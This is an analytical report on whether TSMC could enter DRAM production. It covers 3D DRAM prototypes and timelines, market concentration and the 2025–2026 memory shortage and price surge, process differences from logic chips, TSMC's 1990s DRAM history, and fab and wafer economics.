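
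*Stratum* argues that 3D DRAM would also be cheaper than HBM because the manufacturer builds the layers on one wafer. To make HBM, it has to drill vertical connections through separate chips and stack them, which lowers yield and requires expensive packaging. 3D DRAM may eventually be cheaper, but manufacturers have been selling HBM for years, and nobody knows what the yield of a 100-layer DRAM chip will be.

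Using 3D DRAM chips that each held a third more data would increase a 48-gigabyte HBM stack to 64 gigabytes with the same number of chips. The manufacturer would have to run HBM's vertical connections through or around the layered array, remove the heat from denser chips, and meet HBM's electrical requirements with a type of cell that is still unstable.

HBM makers have other ways to add capacity in the meantime. 권 describes a roadmap from a Korean society of semiconductor engineers in which stacks grow to 20 to 24 chips by 2031. Going from 16 chips to 24 would increase a stack's capacity by 50%, more than the first generation of 3D DRAM seems likely to offer. Micron intends to base HBM5 on its flat 1δ generation. Nvidia could get larger HBM stacks from its existing suppliers before 3D DRAM is ready, if those suppliers have enough DRAM chips to build them.

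3D DRAM is easily confused with SK hynix's "3D stacked DRAM", which is finished DRAM placed directly on top of a processor, as 권 (2026) explains in *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결"*. SK hynix hopes this will allow tens of times as many connections as HBM has. Its vice president Joo Young-pyo argued in August that there is limited room beside a processor for more HBM, so the memory will have to go on top, according to 최 (2026) in *"에이전트 AI 시대, 메모리가 성능 가른다"…SK하이닉스 '3D 적층' 해법 제시*. The difficulty is heat, since AI processors are among the hottest chips. Micron is working on the same idea under the name vHBM. SAIMEMORY, a Japanese company, has bonded eight very thin DRAM wafers to a logic wafer and calls the result "3D Memory", according to material from the VLSI Symposium (2026).

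In all these designs, the cells within each DRAM chip still sit in a single layer. This matters for the TSMC story because Hsu, the executive reportedly leading the project, works on packaging. Placing finished DRAM on a processor would be a natural extension of that work, but TSMC would still have to buy the DRAM. 張's summary of The Information's report describes a technology for storing more data in a given space, which sounds more like layered cells. If the two sources meant memory on top of a processor, the plan would be easier to carry out and much less threatening to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

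### Prototypes and target dates

Published prototypes of 3D DRAM have far fewer layers than a commercial chip would need. Lee and colleagues compare five that keep the capacitor:

| Developer | Year presented | Layers | Transistor material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2023 | 6 | Crystalline silicon |
| SK hynix | 2024 | 5 | Crystalline silicon |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2024 | 4 | Oxide semiconductor |
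| imec | 2025 | 3 | Crystalline silicon |
| Kioxia | 2025 | 8 | Oxide semiconductor |

The teams measured individual transistors, but according to Lee and colleagues, none reported quantitative results for the whole layered array. The prototypes therefore show that the structure is possible at a small scale, but not whether millions of such cells would work together. imec has also projected that successive generations would need 100, 150 and 200 layers, which is far more than three and reasonably close to SK hynix's plans.

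I-Connect007's *Samsung Reportedly Achieves Technical Breakthrough, Stacking 3D DRAM to 16 Layers* (2024) relayed Korean reports, which cited industry sources, that Samsung had reached 16 layers and Micron 8. The article placed the technology at the feasibility stage, with a goal of commercial production by 2030. These layer counts are higher than those in the conference papers, but the two sets are hard to compare because a 16-layer stack may not have contained 16 layers of working memory cells.

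SK hynix's 2031 target is more recent and comes from a named engineer. Micron has been vaguer. Patel and colleagues report that its speaker at a major chip conference in December 2023 gave a heavily qualified estimate of "within 10 years" and showed an imec roadmap that put the move to 3D DRAM between 2030 and 2035. Micron's latest plans emphasise wafer bonding and finer lithography for flat DRAM.

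The Korean engineering society's roadmap, presented in late November 2026, forecasts 3D DRAM from the mid-2030s, a more cautious view than SK hynix's. It includes the possibility that manufacturers will skip 4F² and go directly to 3D DRAM. Yang Jun-mo, the researcher who presented the memory forecasts, doubted the schedule of the Chinese producer CXMT, which plans to show 4F² DRAM by the end of 2026. Yang expected at least 18 months between the first samples and mass production, and thought a yield above 85% would be hard to reach.

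4F² is a smaller change than 3D DRAM, so 18 months is probably the minimum for 3D DRAM. To meet its target, SK hynix would need convincing samples of a 100-layer chip by about the middle of 2029, and its published prototype had five layers. Large volumes are possible in the early 2030s, but the mid-2030s seem at least as likely. To deliver 3D DRAM before then, TSMC would have to be faster than the most experienced companies in the field. Even 3D DRAM that arrived on SK hynix's schedule would do little to relieve the shortage that reportedly led Nvidia to ask.

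## Why three companies make most DRAM and why supply is short

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 94% in the spring of 2025. Memory now costs several times what it did then, even though other suppliers have gained share, so another supplier wouldn't necessarily lower prices. How much TSMC could change depends on why so few companies make DRAM and why they can't make enough of it.

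### Market shares in the third quarter of 2026

TrendForce put DRAM revenue for the quarter at $192.6 billion (Evertiq, 2026, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*). Samsung had 37.8% of it, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, found almost the same shares and ranked China's CXMT fourth with 9% (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

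These are shares of revenue, so they depend on prices and on how many chips each company sells. A year earlier SK hynix was ahead of Samsung, by 33.2% to 32.6%, according to TrendForce (2025). It then lost ground, partly because more of its output was HBM, while ordinary DRAM had become the faster-growing business. The larger share of HBM held back SK hynix's average price in the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce explained in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

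The three producers have nearly the whole HBM market. SK hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter, down from 64% a year before, while Samsung had 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). For the third quarter, the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred these figures from the exports of the Korean provinces where each company works, so they are less precise than company accounts. But UBS also expects Samsung to lead in 2027, with 41% of HBM output measured in bits against 39% for SK hynix. Nvidia's HBM suppliers are therefore becoming more evenly matched even without TSMC.

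HBM also brought in only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and 14% of SK hynix's, according to Bernstein's estimates.

### How the market narrowed to three

In the mid-1990s about twenty companies made DRAM. Industry standards fix how a DRAM chip connects and behaves, so buyers can usually replace one maker's chip with another's and choose mainly on price. The company with the lowest cost per bit can survive prices that ruin the others.

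A large producer lowers that cost by spreading the expense of building fabs and developing each new process over more chips. A modern DRAM fab costs well over ten billion dollars, and the owner has to spend most of the money before selling a chip.

The other advantage is learning. Engineers find the causes of defects by making many chips, so yield rises with experience. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that, across seven generations of DRAM made between 1974 and 1992, costs fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a company that had made eight times as many chips as a rival would have roughly half its costs.

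Irwin and Klenow also found that companies carried little of this learning from one generation to the next. If that still holds, the move to 3D DRAM would be a better time for TSMC to enter than any recent flat generation, because nobody has made 3D DRAM in volume. But their data are more than thirty years old, and the existing producers' skill with capacitors, testing and repair would presumably still help them.

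High fixed costs also make DRAM slumps unusually deep. Once a fab exists, running it makes sense as long as chip prices cover materials, power and wages, even if the company never recovers what it paid for the building and machines. Producers therefore keep making chips when demand weakens, and prices fall further. Fabs ordered in a boom often open during the slump and make it worse.

Such slumps bankrupted two of the larger makers. Qimonda, a German company spun off from the chipmaker Infineon in 2006, filed for insolvency in January 2009 after prices collapsed. It had also relied on capacitors etched into trenches in the silicon, while most of its rivals built theirs above the transistor, and it ran out of money while switching to the other design. Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of several Japanese electronics companies, sought bankruptcy protection in February 2012 after falling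 prices and a strong yen made its debts unmanageable. Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in 2013 and kept its main factory in Hiroshima running, so the industry had one fewer competitor but kept that factory's capacity.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were the only large makers left. In the third quarter of 2021 they had 44%, 27.2% and 22.9% of the market, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*.

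### CXMT, Nanya and the other small makers

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is the only company to have joined the leading group since then. Its market share rose from less than 1% in 2023 to 10% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). Its share fell to 9% in the third quarter, although its revenue of 118.7 billion yuan was about seven times that of a year earlier.

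CXMT's gross margin that quarter was 89.5%, 박 reported. The company attributes this to the worldwide shortage, higher prices, larger sales and lower production costs. Such a high margin at the newest large producer suggests that scarcity currently matters more to profits than having the lowest costs. While prices stayed this high, TSMC could probably make money on DRAM even if its costs were well above Samsung's.

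CXMT is also moving into more demanding products. In 2026, it earned more from servers than from phones for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis*. It has reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the newest kind of low-power memory, according to the headline of TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

CXMT's main constraint is access to equipment. The United States has restricted exports of advanced DRAM equipment to China since October 2022, and TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* describes Chinese suppliers as limited by equipment restrictions. CXMT is also missing out on the most expensive memory, and Counterpoint expects its share to come under further pressure as its rivals ship more HBM4. An American buyer such as Nvidia would also have to consider the political risk of relying on CXMT, a risk it would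 largely avoid by buying memory from TSMC.

Nanya Technology, the largest Taiwanese DRAM maker, had third-quarter revenue of $4.2 billion, about 2% of the market and one-seventeenth of Samsung's. Nanya and two other Taiwanese companies, Winbond and PSMC, concentrate on older kinds of memory that the three largest producers are abandoning as they move to newer processes. This has been very profitable lately. Nanya's revenue rose 60% in one quarter and Winbond's rose 49%, while the whole market grew 24.5%. But Nanya has far less money than the larger producers to develop leading processes, and its gains depend on them staying out of older memory.

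PSMC makes some DRAM under its own name and already makes some as a foundry for other companies, though with mature processes. TSMC could also make DRAM under contract without giving up the foundry model.

### How far an entrant would dilute the market

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Taking TrendForce's third-quarter shares for the three producers, Counterpoint's 9% for CXMT, and the shares implied by the revenue of Nanya and Winbond gives:

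37.8² + 28.7² + 20.6² + 9² + 2.2² + 0.8² ≈ 2,763

The American merger guidelines of 2023 class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Suppose that an entrant with a fraction s of the market took its sales from all the existing companies in proportion to their size. The new index would be:

(1 − s)² × 2,763 + (100 × s)²

| | Index | Number of equal-sized companies with the same index |
|---|---|---|
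| Third quarter of 2026 | 2,763 | 3.6 |
| With an entrant at 5% | 2,519 | 4.0 |
| With an entrant at 10% | 2,338 | 4.3 |

If the entrant took sales only from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the index would be slightly lower, at about 2,490 or 2,280. Either way the market would remain highly concentrated. By this formula, no single entrant could bring the index below 1,800. The index is lowest, at about 2,165, when the entrant has 22% of the market, and rises beyond that because of the entrant's own size.

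Even a 5% share would be a considerable achievement. It is more than twice Nanya's share and would have brought in $9.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The calculation also assumes that TSMC would compete with all the existing producers. A joint project with one of them would reduce concentration less.

Such dilution has happened over the past year. Based on Counterpoint's shares, the index was about 3,110 in the second quarter of 2025, not far below the 3,200 implied by the 2021 figures. It has since fallen by about 350 points as CXMT grew and SK hynix lost share. That drop is roughly midway between the effects of the two hypothetical entrants. Prices rose steeply over the same period. CXMT's growth may have limited the increase, but demand was too strong for a fourth large supplier to stop it.

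Some DRAM makers colluded even when the market had more suppliers than it does now. Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida all pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002.

HBM is even more concentrated, with an index of about 3,900 based on Counterpoint's second-quarter shares. An entrant with 10% of HBM would lower the index to roughly 3,260, still above the current figure for DRAM as a whole. Even a small entrant might be valuable to Nvidia, which has only three HBM suppliers to choose from.

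### Why memory is short

AI raises demand for both HBM, which accelerators need, and ordinary DRAM, which the servers around them need in large amounts. Counterpoint attributes much of the recent growth to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps and rely heavily on a server's central processors. AI data centres used to have about four graphics processors, the kind in Nvidia's accelerators, for each central processor. The ratio has fallen to two to one and is heading towards one to one, according to Counterpoint's analysis in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

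As a result, revenue from ordinary DRAM has grown faster than revenue from HBM. In the year to the third quarter, HBM revenue almost doubled, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, rose by 500% and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power type, rose by nearly 400%. 3D DRAM might therefore be used outside HBM stacks, replacing some of the ordinary memory in Nvidia's racks.

HBM worsens the shortage of ordinary DRAM because it uses more silicon per bit. Micron said in 2024 that its HBM3E needed about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5 made with the same process. HBM chips are larger because they need room for extra connections, and stacking them lowers the yield. If a producer making only DDR5 moved a tenth of its wafers to HBM3E, its DDR5 output would fall by 10% and its total bit output by nearly 7%.

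Producers can also move wafers from HBM back to other DRAM. In 2026, SK hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, and customers delayed their approval. It then switched some capacity back to DDR5 and LPDDR5, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). But moving capacity between products only changes which buyers face a shortage. In the second quarter, most of the additional capacity went to servers, and suppliers' stocks were at historic lows.

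The lasting remedy is more cleanroom space, which takes years to build. According to Counterpoint, the main new fabs will not start production until 2028. In November 2025, Samsung said that P5, its next large plant at Pyeongtaek in South Korea, would start production in 2028. In December 2025, Micron said that its new fab in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, but a fab needs many more months to reach full output.

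Buying a plant is faster than building one. Report titles listed with TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) suggest that Micron agreed in January 2026 to buy PSMC's Tongluo fab in Taiwan, and that TrendForce expected the fab to add to DRAM supply in 2027. So even an experienced DRAM maker with a finished building needs about a year or more to add supply.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Most large buyers pay contract prices, negotiated with the producers to cover a quarter or longer. In November 2025 TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 45–50% in the last quarter of the year. TrendForce predicted a further rise of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026. Together, these increases would nearly triple the price in six months.

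Judging by revenue, these forecasts seem to have been roughly right. DRAM revenue was about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $155 billion in the second. Producers shipped only slightly more bits in the second quarter than in the first, so most of the 59.5% increase in revenue came from higher prices.

In the third quarter of 2026, the average price of all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, according to Counterpoint. Revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits sold had grown by only about 4%. If both comparisons cover the same twelve months, the average price was about four and a half times its year-earlier level of roughly $3.40 per gigabyte. Jeongku Choi, a senior analyst at Counterpoint, described the market as a supercycle driven by price rather than volume, in which customers worry more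 about securing supply than about price.

Price increases are getting smaller. TrendForce forecast rises of 13–18% for ordinary DRAM in the third quarter and 10–15% in the fourth. It says the increases are slowing because long-term contracts with price ceilings cover almost half of the volume customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can't absorb much more. An increase of 10% every quarter would still raise prices 46% over a year.

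### How long the shortage may last

The producers reportedly expect the shortage to last until at least 2028. In its November 2026 outlook, Counterpoint expects prices to stay strong throughout 2027 because the main new fabs won't arrive until 2028 and long-term contracts support prices in the meantime. TrendForce also expects HBM suppliers to keep their pricing power through 2027. Both firms rely partly on what the producers disclose about their own plans, so their forecasts are not fully independent. The producers may want customers to expect a shortage, but fabs that are still unfinished in 2027 can't add to that year's supply.

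The more dramatic forecasts are harder to assess. In its article on TSMC, Europa Press links to its 20 April 2026 story reporting that supply would cover only 60% of demand at the end of 2027. The link doesn't include the forecaster's name. The figure also depends on the price at which demand is measured. Customers want much less memory at the new price of $15 per gigabyte than at the old price of $3.40, so supply that would meet 60% of demand at the old price may meet all of it at the new one.

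SK hynix reportedly expects that prices of memory for computers and storage drives will not fall before 2030. Notarianni links to an earlier story on the same Italian site, Macitynet, which attributes this view to the company without naming an executive. It is the longest of the forecasts, and SK hynix, as a seller, benefits if people believe it. Customers who expect years of scarcity are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices, and investors are more willing to pay for new fabs. The forecast may still be right, but this interest is a reason to give more weight to fab schedules and shipments.

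Buyers who expect a shortage can also add to demand by ordering more memory. North American cloud companies signed long-term agreements in 2026 and then ordered more server memory beyond those agreements, which TrendForce considers the main reason for the third quarter's price increases. They may need all of it, but if they are ordering extra because they fear running short, their orders could drop sharply once memory becomes easier to get.

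Another TrendForce forecast raises doubts about how long customers can keep paying. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published in August, predicts that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash memory would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If the companies' capital spending in 2025 was 100, they would spend about 93 on memory in 2026 and 202 in 2027. Their spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from about 105 to 95.

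Cloud companies may not accept that. They could delay data centres or find ways to use less memory, and prices would then rise less than TrendForce assumed. Nvidia also has a strong motive to look for more supply, because its customers could end up spending money on memory that they would otherwise spend on its processors.

Investors also became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026, when chip shares fell sharply. Share prices reflect worries about the whole AI boom, so the fall isn't a forecast that DRAM will soon be oversupplied. The title of a January TrendForce report, "AI Reshapes Memory: Market Revenue to Peak by 2027", sounds more like such a forecast, but "peak" may only mean that revenue would reach a record that year.

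The main reason to expect a later glut is that many companies are expanding at once. TrendForce already expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter of 2026 as suppliers add capacity and move to newer processes. Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027, the Tongluo and Idaho fabs should follow that year, and the largest group of new plants is due in 2028. CXMT has very large profits to invest, though it can't buy every machine it wants.

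TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that long-term contracts could make the DRAM cycle less volatile, with operating margins settling above the averages of earlier cycles. But a price ceiling protects the buyer, and producers would need firm commitments on volume or a minimum price to protect them in a slump. Customers would also have a strong reason to renegotiate if market prices fell far below their contract prices.

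Supply therefore seems likely to stay tight through 2027 and ease somewhat from 2028 if the new fabs open on time. The shortage could last until 2030, but only if AI demand keeps outgrowing the largest expansion the industry has planned. The three producers' new fabs would probably be running before TSMC sold any 3D DRAM.

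## What TSMC would need to make DRAM

TSMC could not make DRAM in one of its existing fabs without changing it. Logic and memory fabs start with the same silicon wafers and share many types of machine, but a logic process is designed to make fast transistors, while a DRAM process is designed to make cells that keep their charge. TSMC did make DRAM in the 1990s, with outside help.

### DRAM and logic processes compared

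Leakage is the clearest difference between logic and DRAM transistors. A transistor in a fast processor might leak about one nanoampere when it is off, which does little harm there. In Samsung's D1b, which has 4-femtofarad capacitors, a leak of that size would empty a cell charged to one volt in about 4 microseconds. The chip refreshes each cell only every 64 milliseconds, 16,000 times as long. If a cell can lose a fifth of its charge between refreshes, the leak has to stay below about 12 femtoamperes, roughly 80,000 times less than in the logic transistor. DRAM makers achieve this with a long channel that dips into the silicon and a negative wordline voltage that holds the transistor firmly off, but this makes the transistor far too slow for a processor.

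A standard logic process has nothing like the DRAM capacitor. TSMC makes trench capacitors in the silicon beneath its packaged processors to steady the power supply, but these are far larger than the ones in a memory cell. To make DRAM, TSMC would have to learn to make billions of tiny capacitors per chip, with an insulator only a few nanometres thick that leaks almost no charge.

Heat makes it difficult to combine the DRAM and logic processes on one wafer. In flat DRAM, the manufacturer builds the capacitors after the transistors and before most of the wiring. Some of the steps need more than 600°C, which can damage the transistors of a modern logic chip. Building the capacitors after the wiring doesn't help, because copper and the delicate insulators around it tolerate only about 400°C. The manufacturer can avoid this conflict by making the cells and the control circuits on separate wafers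 and joining them after the hot steps.

DRAM also needs much less wiring than logic. A memory array repeats one simple pattern, so about four metal layers are enough, while an advanced processor may have fifteen or more. When TSMC began to offer DRAM inside logic chips, it added two metal layers to a traditional DRAM design to connect the memory to the rest of the chip (TSMC, 1999). A logic fab therefore has more wiring equipment than a DRAM fab could use, but too few machines for deep etching and for coating narrow cavities.

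The daily work also differs. A DRAM fab makes a few designs in enormous numbers, and its engineers test and repair every chip, while a foundry makes hundreds of designs for different customers. *Taiwan* (2009), a Cadence blog post by a former employee of a Taiwanese chipmaker that switched from DRAM to foundry work, says the two businesses have quite different tools, logistics and customer relations, but that the transition is possible. That company's move was probably easier than the reverse move reported for TSMC, because the company could take its logic processes from TSMC.

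### Skills that would carry over

TSMC's most useful experience is in bonding and packaging. It already joins chips with the copper-to-copper bonds that 3D DRAM would need between the cells and the control circuits, and it could make the control wafer with its existing processes.

TSMC's newest transistors also start the same way as the silicon prototypes of 3D DRAM. To make its 2-nanometre chips, the company grows alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon. But a logic transistor needs only a few sheets, while SK hynix wants 100 layers in its first 3D product, so TSMC has no experience with the strain and the very deep openings of a tall stack. The patents that Liu Pei-chen mentioned show that TSMC has studied relevant structures, but making them at a good yield would take much more work.

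TSMC may also have built working experimental DRAM cells, each with one transistor and one capacitor, in the wiring layers above a processor (快科技, *台积电BEOL内存杀到！0.017平方微米单元面积硬刚3D DRAM*, 2026). The cells reportedly run at 0.75 volts, keep their data for more than 128 milliseconds, complete a read or write in under 8 nanoseconds and survive more than 100 trillion cycles. The article, from a Chinese technology site, gives no source for these figures. If they are right, TSMC can make a capacitor and a low-leakage transistor at temperatures low enough not to damage finished wiring.

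These cells are meant to replace SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, which needs six transistors per bit. The 0.017 square micrometres in 快科技's headline is the size of an SRAM cell in TSMC's upcoming A14 process, so the headline's comparison with 3D DRAM is wrong. A flat 6F² DRAM cell with an F of 15 nanometres would cover about 0.00135 square micrometres, less than a tenth of that area. More memory inside the processor would reduce traffic to HBM, but it couldn't replace tens of gigabytes of HBM.

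TSMC would still have to develop or license the layered array and the methods for testing and repairing it. It could hire people with some of this knowledge, as it did when Hsu came from Micron. Hiring whole teams from Samsung or SK hynix would be risky, because South Korea protects DRAM technology by law and has prosecuted former Samsung employees over its transfer to CXMT.

### TSMC's record in memory

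TSMC mass-produced ordinary DRAM about 30 years ago, as 서 says, so statements that it has never made memory are wrong. It made some DRAM as early as 1992, according to the company history *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*. TSMC (1996) announced that Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, would provide information and assistance for a 0.35-micron DRAM process. In return, TSMC would make 16-megabit or more advanced DRAM chips for Fujitsu from 1997 through 2000.

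Production began on schedule. TSMC (1997) reported that its fourth fab had launched the process for volume production of 16-megabit DRAM at the end of 1996. The process used two metal layers and four layers of polysilicon, a conductive form of silicon, and fitted 440 chips on an 8-inch wafer, including faulty ones. If all 440 worked, they would together store about 7 gigabits, less than half the capacity of one ordinary 16-gigabit chip today.

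TSMC did this as a foundry, and the DRAM belonged to its customers. According to its annual report for 1997, TSMC's charter prevented it from designing or making chips under its own brand.

TSMC's affiliate Vanguard International Semiconductor, in which it held about 40%, tried to compete in DRAM with its own technology. The former employee who wrote the Cadence post worked for Vanguard's American design arm in 1999 and recalls four or five designs running on five different processes, none of them successful. In December 1999 Vanguard's board gave up on in-house development. The company laid off its Californian designers, took a charge of about $100 million and bought a 0.18-micron process and proven chip designs from Mitsubishi, which it had working by about mid-2000. Vanguard later decided to stop making DRAM in mid-2004 and concentrate on foundry work (Ken, 2003, *Vanguard Int'l to withdraw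 from DRAM market in mid-2004*).

This is the best precedent for TSMC's choice between developing a process and licensing one, because the same company, using the same fabs, failed with its own process and succeeded within months with one it bought from Mitsubishi. However, Mitsubishi's process was already proven, and nobody has a proven 3D DRAM process to sell. Licensing can also mean giving the partner production capacity, as most Taiwanese DRAM makers did in the 1990s. Lin notes in *The memory industry (3)* that this could leave them under their partners' control.

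TSMC's other DRAM investment was a way to get more logic capacity. TSMC (1999) agreed to buy 30% of Acer Semiconductor, a DRAM maker with one fab, and to help turn it into a foundry. TSMC took over the rest of the company in 2000. Acer Semiconductor had lost money as a joint venture with Texas Instruments, according to Tech Monitor. DRAM makers lost about $12 billion on sales of about $14 billion in 1998, by the Cadence post's estimate, so TSMC had good reason to prefer logic.

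TSMC went on making DRAM inside logic chips for years. The first version, in 1999, offered between 1 and 64 megabits per chip. TSMC later used a 90-nanometre version to make the graphics memory for Microsoft's Xbox 360. TSMC (2007) announced a working 65-nanometre device. Customers bought this memory because it was on the same chip as their logic, so TSMC never had to match Samsung's cost per bit.

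### The cost of a new or converted fab

Micron has recently bought a plant to convert to DRAM and started building a new fab. It agreed to pay PSMC $1.8 billion for the plant, in Tongluo (Bloomberg, *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication Site for $1.8 Billion*, 2026). The companies announced the deal on 17 January, and Micron completed it on 15 March, gaining about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom that it planned to start refitting that month (Micron, 2026). Micron expected meaningful wafer output in the second half of 2027 and meaningful shipments from its 2028 fiscal year, which begins around September 2027.

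Micron also agreed to help PSMC with its older DRAM products, as Tom's Hardware's *Micron acquires PSMC fab site in Taiwan for USD1.8 billion* explains. TSMC couldn't offer that help, so it might have to pay another owner more or offer logic technology instead.

Micron plans to invest about $24 billion over ten years in a new Singapore fab with 700,000 square feet of cleanroom. The fab will make flash memory, which needs deep etching and deposition similar to those for 3D DRAM. The investment is about $34,000 per square foot, so a new fab with as much cleanroom as Tongluo would cost roughly $10.3 billion. Micron paid $6,000 per square foot for the Tongluo site, before refitting it.

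If machines account for three quarters of the Singapore cost, equipping Tongluo would cost another $7.7 billion and bring the total to $9.5 billion. Buying a plant would then save less than a tenth of the cost, so the main advantage would be saving time.

TSMC could afford either. In January 2026 it planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for the year, so $10 billion would be less than a fifth of that. Matching the largest producers would cost far more. Samsung's two P5 fabs at Pyeongtaek will cost more than 160 trillion won, or about $110 billion at 1,450 won to the dollar, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, which cites the Seoul Economic Daily.

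Nvidia would probably have to share the cost, because TSMC has reportedly turned down a much smaller request from it. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked TSMC to set up a packaging line for Nvidia alone, outside TSMC's own plants. The line would have used CoWoS, TSMC's main method of joining processors with HBM. TSMC's senior managers were sceptical and the meeting became tense, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Rumored to Request CoWoS Dedicated Line, but TSMC Declines* (2024), which relays a report by Taiwan's Mirror Media based on unnamed sources.

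That story is a rumour, but the managers' objection would make sense. A dedicated line ties TSMC's money and engineers to one customer's orders, and other customers wanted the same scarce packaging. A DRAM fab for Nvidia would leave TSMC more dependent on one customer's orders, but it would be less likely to offend others, since TSMC has no other DRAM customers.

TSMC has used customers' money for this purpose before. In 1995 it started taking deposits from customers who wanted guaranteed capacity, and those deposits helped pay for its fourth fab, which later made 16-megabit DRAM. Nvidia could pay a similar deposit, or promise to buy a fixed number of wafers for several years.

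### Revenue and profit per wafer

Neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish what they earn per wafer, so any comparison needs assumptions. Common industry estimates put the price of a 3-nanometre logic wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre one at about $30,000. At a gross margin of 60%, close to TSMC's in late 2025, the gross profit per wafer would be $12,000 and $18,000, respectively.

For flat DRAM, assume that a wafer yields 1,500 good 16-gigabit chips and costs $6,000 to process, including the wear on machines. The wafer then holds 24,000 gigabits. At the third-quarter average of $1.90 per gigabit:

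24,000 × $1.90 = $45,600 in revenue, and $45,600 − $6,000 = $39,600 in gross profit

The 87% margin is close to the 89.5% CXMT reported, so the assumptions seem reasonable. A year earlier, at about $0.425 per gigabit ($3.40 per gigabyte), the same wafer would have brought in $10,200, for a gross profit of $4,200.

For 3D DRAM, the table uses the earlier hypothetical wafer, which holds a third more data and costs twice as much to process.

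| Wafer | Revenue | Gross profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | $20,000 | $12,000 | 60% |
| 2-nanometre logic | $30,000 | $18,000 | 60% |
| Flat DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | $45,600 | $39,600 | 87% |
| Flat DRAM, a year earlier | $10,200 | $4,200 | 41% |
| 3D DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | $60,800 | $48,800 | 80% |
| 3D DRAM, a year earlier | $13,600 | $1,600 | 12% |
| 3D DRAM at half the yield, third quarter of 2026 | $30,400 | $18,400 | 61% |
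| 3D DRAM at half the yield, a year earlier | $6,800 | −$5,200 | −76% |

At current prices, a DRAM wafer earns more than twice as much as the most advanced logic wafer. This is consistent with Samsung and SK hynix each having overtaken TSMC in quarterly profit by June. At the price of a year earlier, which was not the bottom of the market, a DRAM wafer would earn about a third as much as a 3-nanometre wafer, and 3D DRAM would barely cover its costs.

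A 3D DRAM wafer would earn as much profit as a 3-nanometre logic wafer if DRAM sold for $0.75 per gigabit, or $6 per gigabyte. The current price is about $15 per gigabyte, so it could fall by 60% before another logic fab would have been the better investment for TSMC. If the yield were half as high, the price needed to match logic would double to $12 per gigabyte, not far below the current price. Yield therefore matters as much as the memory price, and TSMC would start with less experience of DRAM yields than Samsung, SK hynix or Micron.

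A foundry contract would shift most of the price risk to Nvidia. TSMC could charge a fixed $24,000 per 3D wafer and earn $12,000 on each, the same as on 3-nanometre logic. With good yield, Nvidia would pay $6 per gigabyte before packaging. That would be a bargain at today's DRAM price but a poor deal at the price of a year earlier, so for Nvidia the contract would work like insurance against another shortage. I would be surprised if TSMC built a DRAM fab on any other terms.

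### The earliest useful output

| Step | Timing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3D DRAM ready | 2029 | 快科技's unconfirmed target for TSMC |
| | 2031 | SK hynix's target for its own product |
| | Mid-2030s | Korean engineering society's roadmap |
| Converted plant | 18 to 24 months from agreement to output | Micron's schedule for Tongluo |
| New fab | About two and a half to three years from ground-breaking | Micron's schedule for Singapore |
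| Customer approval | 9 to 12 months | Assumption |
| End of the shortage | Some relief from 2028, or 2030 at the latest | Forecasts discussed above |

Customers test memory from a new factory before they rely on it, even when the supplier is experienced. According to Borecraft, Samsung is building its second P5 fab as an exact structural copy of the first so that customers won't have to approve its chips again. TSMC would have no earlier DRAM fab to copy. Testing an entirely new type of chip would probably take longer than nine to twelve months, given that SK hynix's HBM4 ran into delays.

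If TSMC committed to making DRAM in January 2027, earlier than any of the reporting suggests, licensed a proven flat process and converted a plant in 20 months, wafers would come out around September 2028. Customers would approve the chips by the summer of 2029. TSMC could then sell into the last part of a long shortage, but only with ordinary DRAM, and only if a future competitor licensed it the process.

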